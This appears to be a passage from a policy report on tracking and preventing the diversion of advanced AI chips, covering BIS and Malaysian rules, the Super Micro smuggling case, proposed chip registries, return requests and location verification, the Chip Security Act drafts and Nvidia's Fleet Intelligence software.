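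The legal obstacle is smaller now. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips, so BIS claims authority over an H100 made in Taiwan and resold within Malaysia. BIS has also required some reports on foreign transactions. In January 2025 it told chip factories to report quarterly on advanced chips they made for certain designers, covering re-exports and in-country transfers as well as exports.

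BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires companies to get a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), or to transfer them within those countries. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the sender meets certain reporting requirements. In these five countries, companies now need permission before many resales that the CNAS draft would have had them report afterwards.

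Companies using the exemption, however, report as a condition of avoiding a licence, and those in the Validated End User programme also report as part of a voluntary arrangement. The CNAS draft would apply to every foreign owner above the threshold, including companies that had asked BIS for nothing. That would still be a large step, although the current administration seems willing to accept some friction with its partners. The November rule warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

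### Malaysia's permit and notice rule

A foreign government can avoid the dispute over American jurisdiction by requiring its own companies to report. Malaysia appeared to do so on 14 July 2025, when its trade ministry, MITI, published *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The ministry announced that all exports of these chips, and all shipments of them through the country, would need a permit. Companies would have to notify the ministry at least 30 days in advance.

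The legal terms are narrower than the announcement. The ministry relied on a section of the Strategic Trade Act that requires notice only if the exporter knows or reasonably suspects that the goods are for misuse or a "restricted activity". Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that a restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction, or a transaction with someone engaged in one. On a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect such a use need not give notice, but the firm could not tell whether the ministry would insist on notice in every case. The directive is broader than the announcement in one respect, because it applies to advanced AI chips from any country, not just American ones.

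A company that knowingly breaks the Malaysian rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. Advance notice gives the ministry a chance to stop a shipment, whereas under the CNAS draft BIS could hear of it two months later. But the Malaysian rule applies only when chips are about to leave or pass through the country. It does not require a company to tell the ministry when it imports chips or sells them to another company in Malaysia, so the ministry cannot tell from these notices who holds the chips.

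The consequences became clear in November 2026, when the United States blacklisted the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six affiliates. Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). It was working with customs to find out whether the companies had re-exported the chips they imported. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked Washington for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

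Malaysia's response only partly matches the resistance Convergence Analysis predicted. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government would not accept conditions that prevented China from investing and producing chips in Malaysia, but his trade minister wanted more information about chip buyers. The CNAS draft would produce much of that information but does not provide for sharing it with other governments. BIS would have to arrange the sharing separately, and Malaysian officials could then check the importers' stocks themselves.

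## Smuggling cases, new checks and the Chip Security Act, 2025 to 2026

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, the American server builder, with conspiring to send AI servers to China. The case is one of the two largest on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. It also matters for registry design, because the men allegedly set out to defeat serial number checks.

### The Super Micro case

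The accused are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The Southeast Asian company then allegedly used a logistics firm to repack servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. It bought roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025, a figure that press reports often mistakenly give as the value of the diverted servers. Prosecutors put a value on the diversion only for a few weeks in spring 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China.

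Prosecutors also allege that the group showed inspectors non-working substitutes with genuine-looking labels after the real servers had left. A registry of serial numbers would not have exposed this. It would have listed the Southeast Asian company as the owner, and every transfer report up to that point could have been accurate. An inspector checking the warehouse against the registry would have found the listed numbers on the substitutes' labels.

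The inspector therefore has to identify the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest quickly screening serial numbers and then confirming some of them by attestation, which a non-working substitute could not pass. They also advise inspectors to check their guides' credentials and look for signs of label tampering. A registry would still help if one of the real servers turned up in China, because the buyer would have to explain why inspectors had seen the same serial number in its warehouse.

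Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), so the charges against them remain allegations. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. About a week before Sun's plea, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

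### Tracing documents and recalling chips

Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 paper compares ten checks that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. It rates each check's effectiveness as low, medium or high. State-backed buyers, companies that buy through shell companies and professional smuggling brokers would find a "high" check hard to evade. A moderately well-funded smuggler acting alone could defeat a "low" one. The ratings are the authors' judgements, and they did not test any of the checks. They rate on-site inspections "high", for example, but cite the Super Micro indictment as a warning of how people can stage an inspection.

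They rate document tracing "low" and think it is mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to forbidden customers. An auditor would pick chips at random and follow each one through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts to its final site. But sellers can forge documents or hide who owns a company, and after a foreign resale the papers may be spread across several countries. Transfer reports have the same weaknesses, so a registry built from them needs some check on the chips themselves.

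The authors rate random return requests "high". CNAS had suggested something similar in 2023, and the 2026 paper sets out how it would work:

1. BIS or an auditor draws serial numbers at random from a registry.
2. The owner of each chip receives a formal request to send it in.
3. The owner ships the chip within 24 to 48 hours, using an established courier, to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office.
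4. Staff there compare the chip's identifiers with the records, check for tampering and send it back.

If the chip arrives late, damaged or not at all, BIS investigates or visits the site. Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived, although a smuggler could fly a single chip from southern China to Singapore within a day. But for every request, the smuggler would first have to get that particular chip back from a customer who was using it. A shell company that had sold all its chips would probably fail the first request.

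Return requests depend on a registry, because BIS cannot demand a chip without knowing that it exists and who should have it. The sampling formula from the 2023 proposals gives the number of requests needed. Avellar and Grunewald want the registry to cover re-exports from other countries as well as American exports, but they doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number. BIS could limit the cost by starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

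The burden on owners should be small. BIS could lend a chip from a reserve stock while it examined the owner's. Data centres also replace faulty chips routinely, although less often than the 5 percent a year that CNAS assumed in 2023. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.

The lower figure also makes false reports of scrapping easier to spot. At 0.45 percent a year, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace about 45, so a report of 500 failures would stand out. But BIS should not treat 0.45 percent as a firm limit, because it comes from a single centre and chips in heavier commercial use may fail more often.

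### Checking location by response time

The other new check that the paper rates "high" is location verification. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, which proves that the right chip answered. The landmark measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

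distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Signals in ordinary optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be poor.

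An early version of the check already works on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check requires no visit, and the manufacturer could install the software as an update. It could run continuously, so inspectors could concentrate on chips that returned suspicious results or did not respond.

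The method can be fooled. Internet traffic usually takes an indirect route, so a practical test has to allow extra time. A smuggler with a faster private connection could use that allowance to make a distant chip seem closer. An owner could also delay a chip's answers to obscure its location, and an attacker who took over a landmark could falsify the measurements. The paper suggests building many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific site.

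The larger gap is that a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected. The method therefore misses diversion in transit or from a warehouse, which is how the Super Micro servers allegedly reached China. The landmarks would have received no response from those servers, but this would have looked suspicious only if BIS had a record showing that the servers should have been running by then.

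Location verification also does not show who owns a chip. If a data centre in Johor sells its chips but leaves them in place, the location checks will return the same results as before. Transfer reports would record that sale but might miss a secret move to China, so the two methods would cover some of each other's gaps.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make checks of this kind a condition of exporting AI chips. Its text has changed several times since its introduction in May 2025, mostly giving the Commerce Department more discretion. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), shows its changes against the earlier text. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, then prepared two versions to attach to the annual defence bill. These were an August 2025 discussion draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm.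 Print 119–8* (2025), and a June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table compares the main terms.

| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | one year | one year |
| What exported chips need | location verification | location verification, by one of several methods | a way to verify whether they have been diverted, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
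| Reports of suspected diversion | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Record of each chip's location and end user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Who must supply data for that record if asked | holders of export licences or other authorisations | the same | anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting the chips |
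| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

None of these versions requires owners to report every resale. The 2025 texts would require a company with a licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under this duty, a licensed reseller in Singapore would not have to report selling 300 servers to a trading company, but it would have to tell BIS if a customer later reported seeing those servers in Shenzhen.

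A duty of this kind gives BIS tips rather than a list of owners, and smugglers will not report themselves. Like the "knowledge" standard in the existing rules, it also gives honest sellers a reason to avoid finding out what happened to their chips.

The June 2026 text changes what triggers a report but, unfortunately, also lets Commerce leave reporting out, because the final rule "may include a reporting requirement". If Commerce included one, companies would have to report whenever a security mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. This trigger is better because a chip that stopped responding would eventually have to be reported even if nobody had evidence of smuggling.

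The record of locations and end users would be very close to a chip registry. It has been optional in each of these texts, so Commerce could decide never to start it. The drafters had not settled its contents in August 2025, when their draft included the bracketed note "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" By June 2026 the text specified the location and current end user of each chip. It had also widened Commerce's power to demand the data, which would now cover sellers and distributors that hold no licence. Commerce could probably use that power to require transfer reports much like those in the CNAS draft rule.

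Two gaps would remain even if Commerce used all its powers. The June text does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, so a domestic buyer planning to smuggle chips abroad might not appear in the record. The second gap is disposal, which the text mentions only in one of the accepted security mechanisms. Under that mechanism, an American-headquartered company or its subsidiary periodically confirms that all its chips are accounted for. To qualify, the company must show that it keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The July 2025 version covered only control and operation.

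### The committee version

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act unanimously in March 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They describe the bill as requiring location verification, which matches the 2025 texts. But the committee's version required only a mechanism that could reliably verify whether a chip had been diverted, according to a passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Commerce could choose among inspections, signals between chips and landmarks, and other methods.

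Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as the Malaysian shell company did by renting space in a data centre. Under the June text, Commerce could solve this by making visits random or giving very short notice. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the June version became law in late December 2026, Commerce would have until about late July 2027 to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, until about late September to propose rules, and until the end of the year to issue the final rule.

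### Industry objections and Nvidia's software

The chip industry opposes the bill, arguing that the technology is untested. Lawmakers have met some of its concerns. Since July 2025, versions of the bill have stated that they do not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a hardware-based location check or any mechanism that would make a chip work less well. The June 2026 version also requires a cost analysis before Commerce writes the rules, and lets Commerce waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they would place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

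Nvidia appears to have been less doubtful in private. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that the company had told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sponsors the bill, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible. Both claims could be true, because a requirement can be feasible but untested.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software uses data from the servers and response times to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia had already made monitoring a condition of official partner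 status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to a report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That weakens the objection that the technology is untested, at least for everyday use. It is weaker evidence of how well the software resists cheating, because most users so far have presumably used it willingly. The number is also small compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips.

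The new requirement targets a real weak point, since Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singaporean company, was a foreign cloud provider. The requirement does not cover distributors, resellers or trading companies, which may hold chips for weeks without switching them on. Nvidia says it will also keep checking at customers' sites that products are still where they should be. The software could give BIS good evidence about the chips it covers, but it does not create a public record of who owns the rest. Nvidia could later relax its own requirement but not a duty in the export rules, which would also bind its competitors.

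### The defence bill

Supporters of the Act want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers then had to agree on a common text, and the chip measures needed the consent of Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee.

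Tim Scott gave his approval on 3 December. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that this was the first time he had signalled support for the chip bills. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. Besides the Chip Security Act, they include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

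Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law. As of 4 December, neither chamber had voted on the combined text, which leaders expected to release within days. The final wording will determine whether Commerce must require reports of suspected diversion, as in the 2025 drafts, or may choose to, as in the June 2026 amendment.
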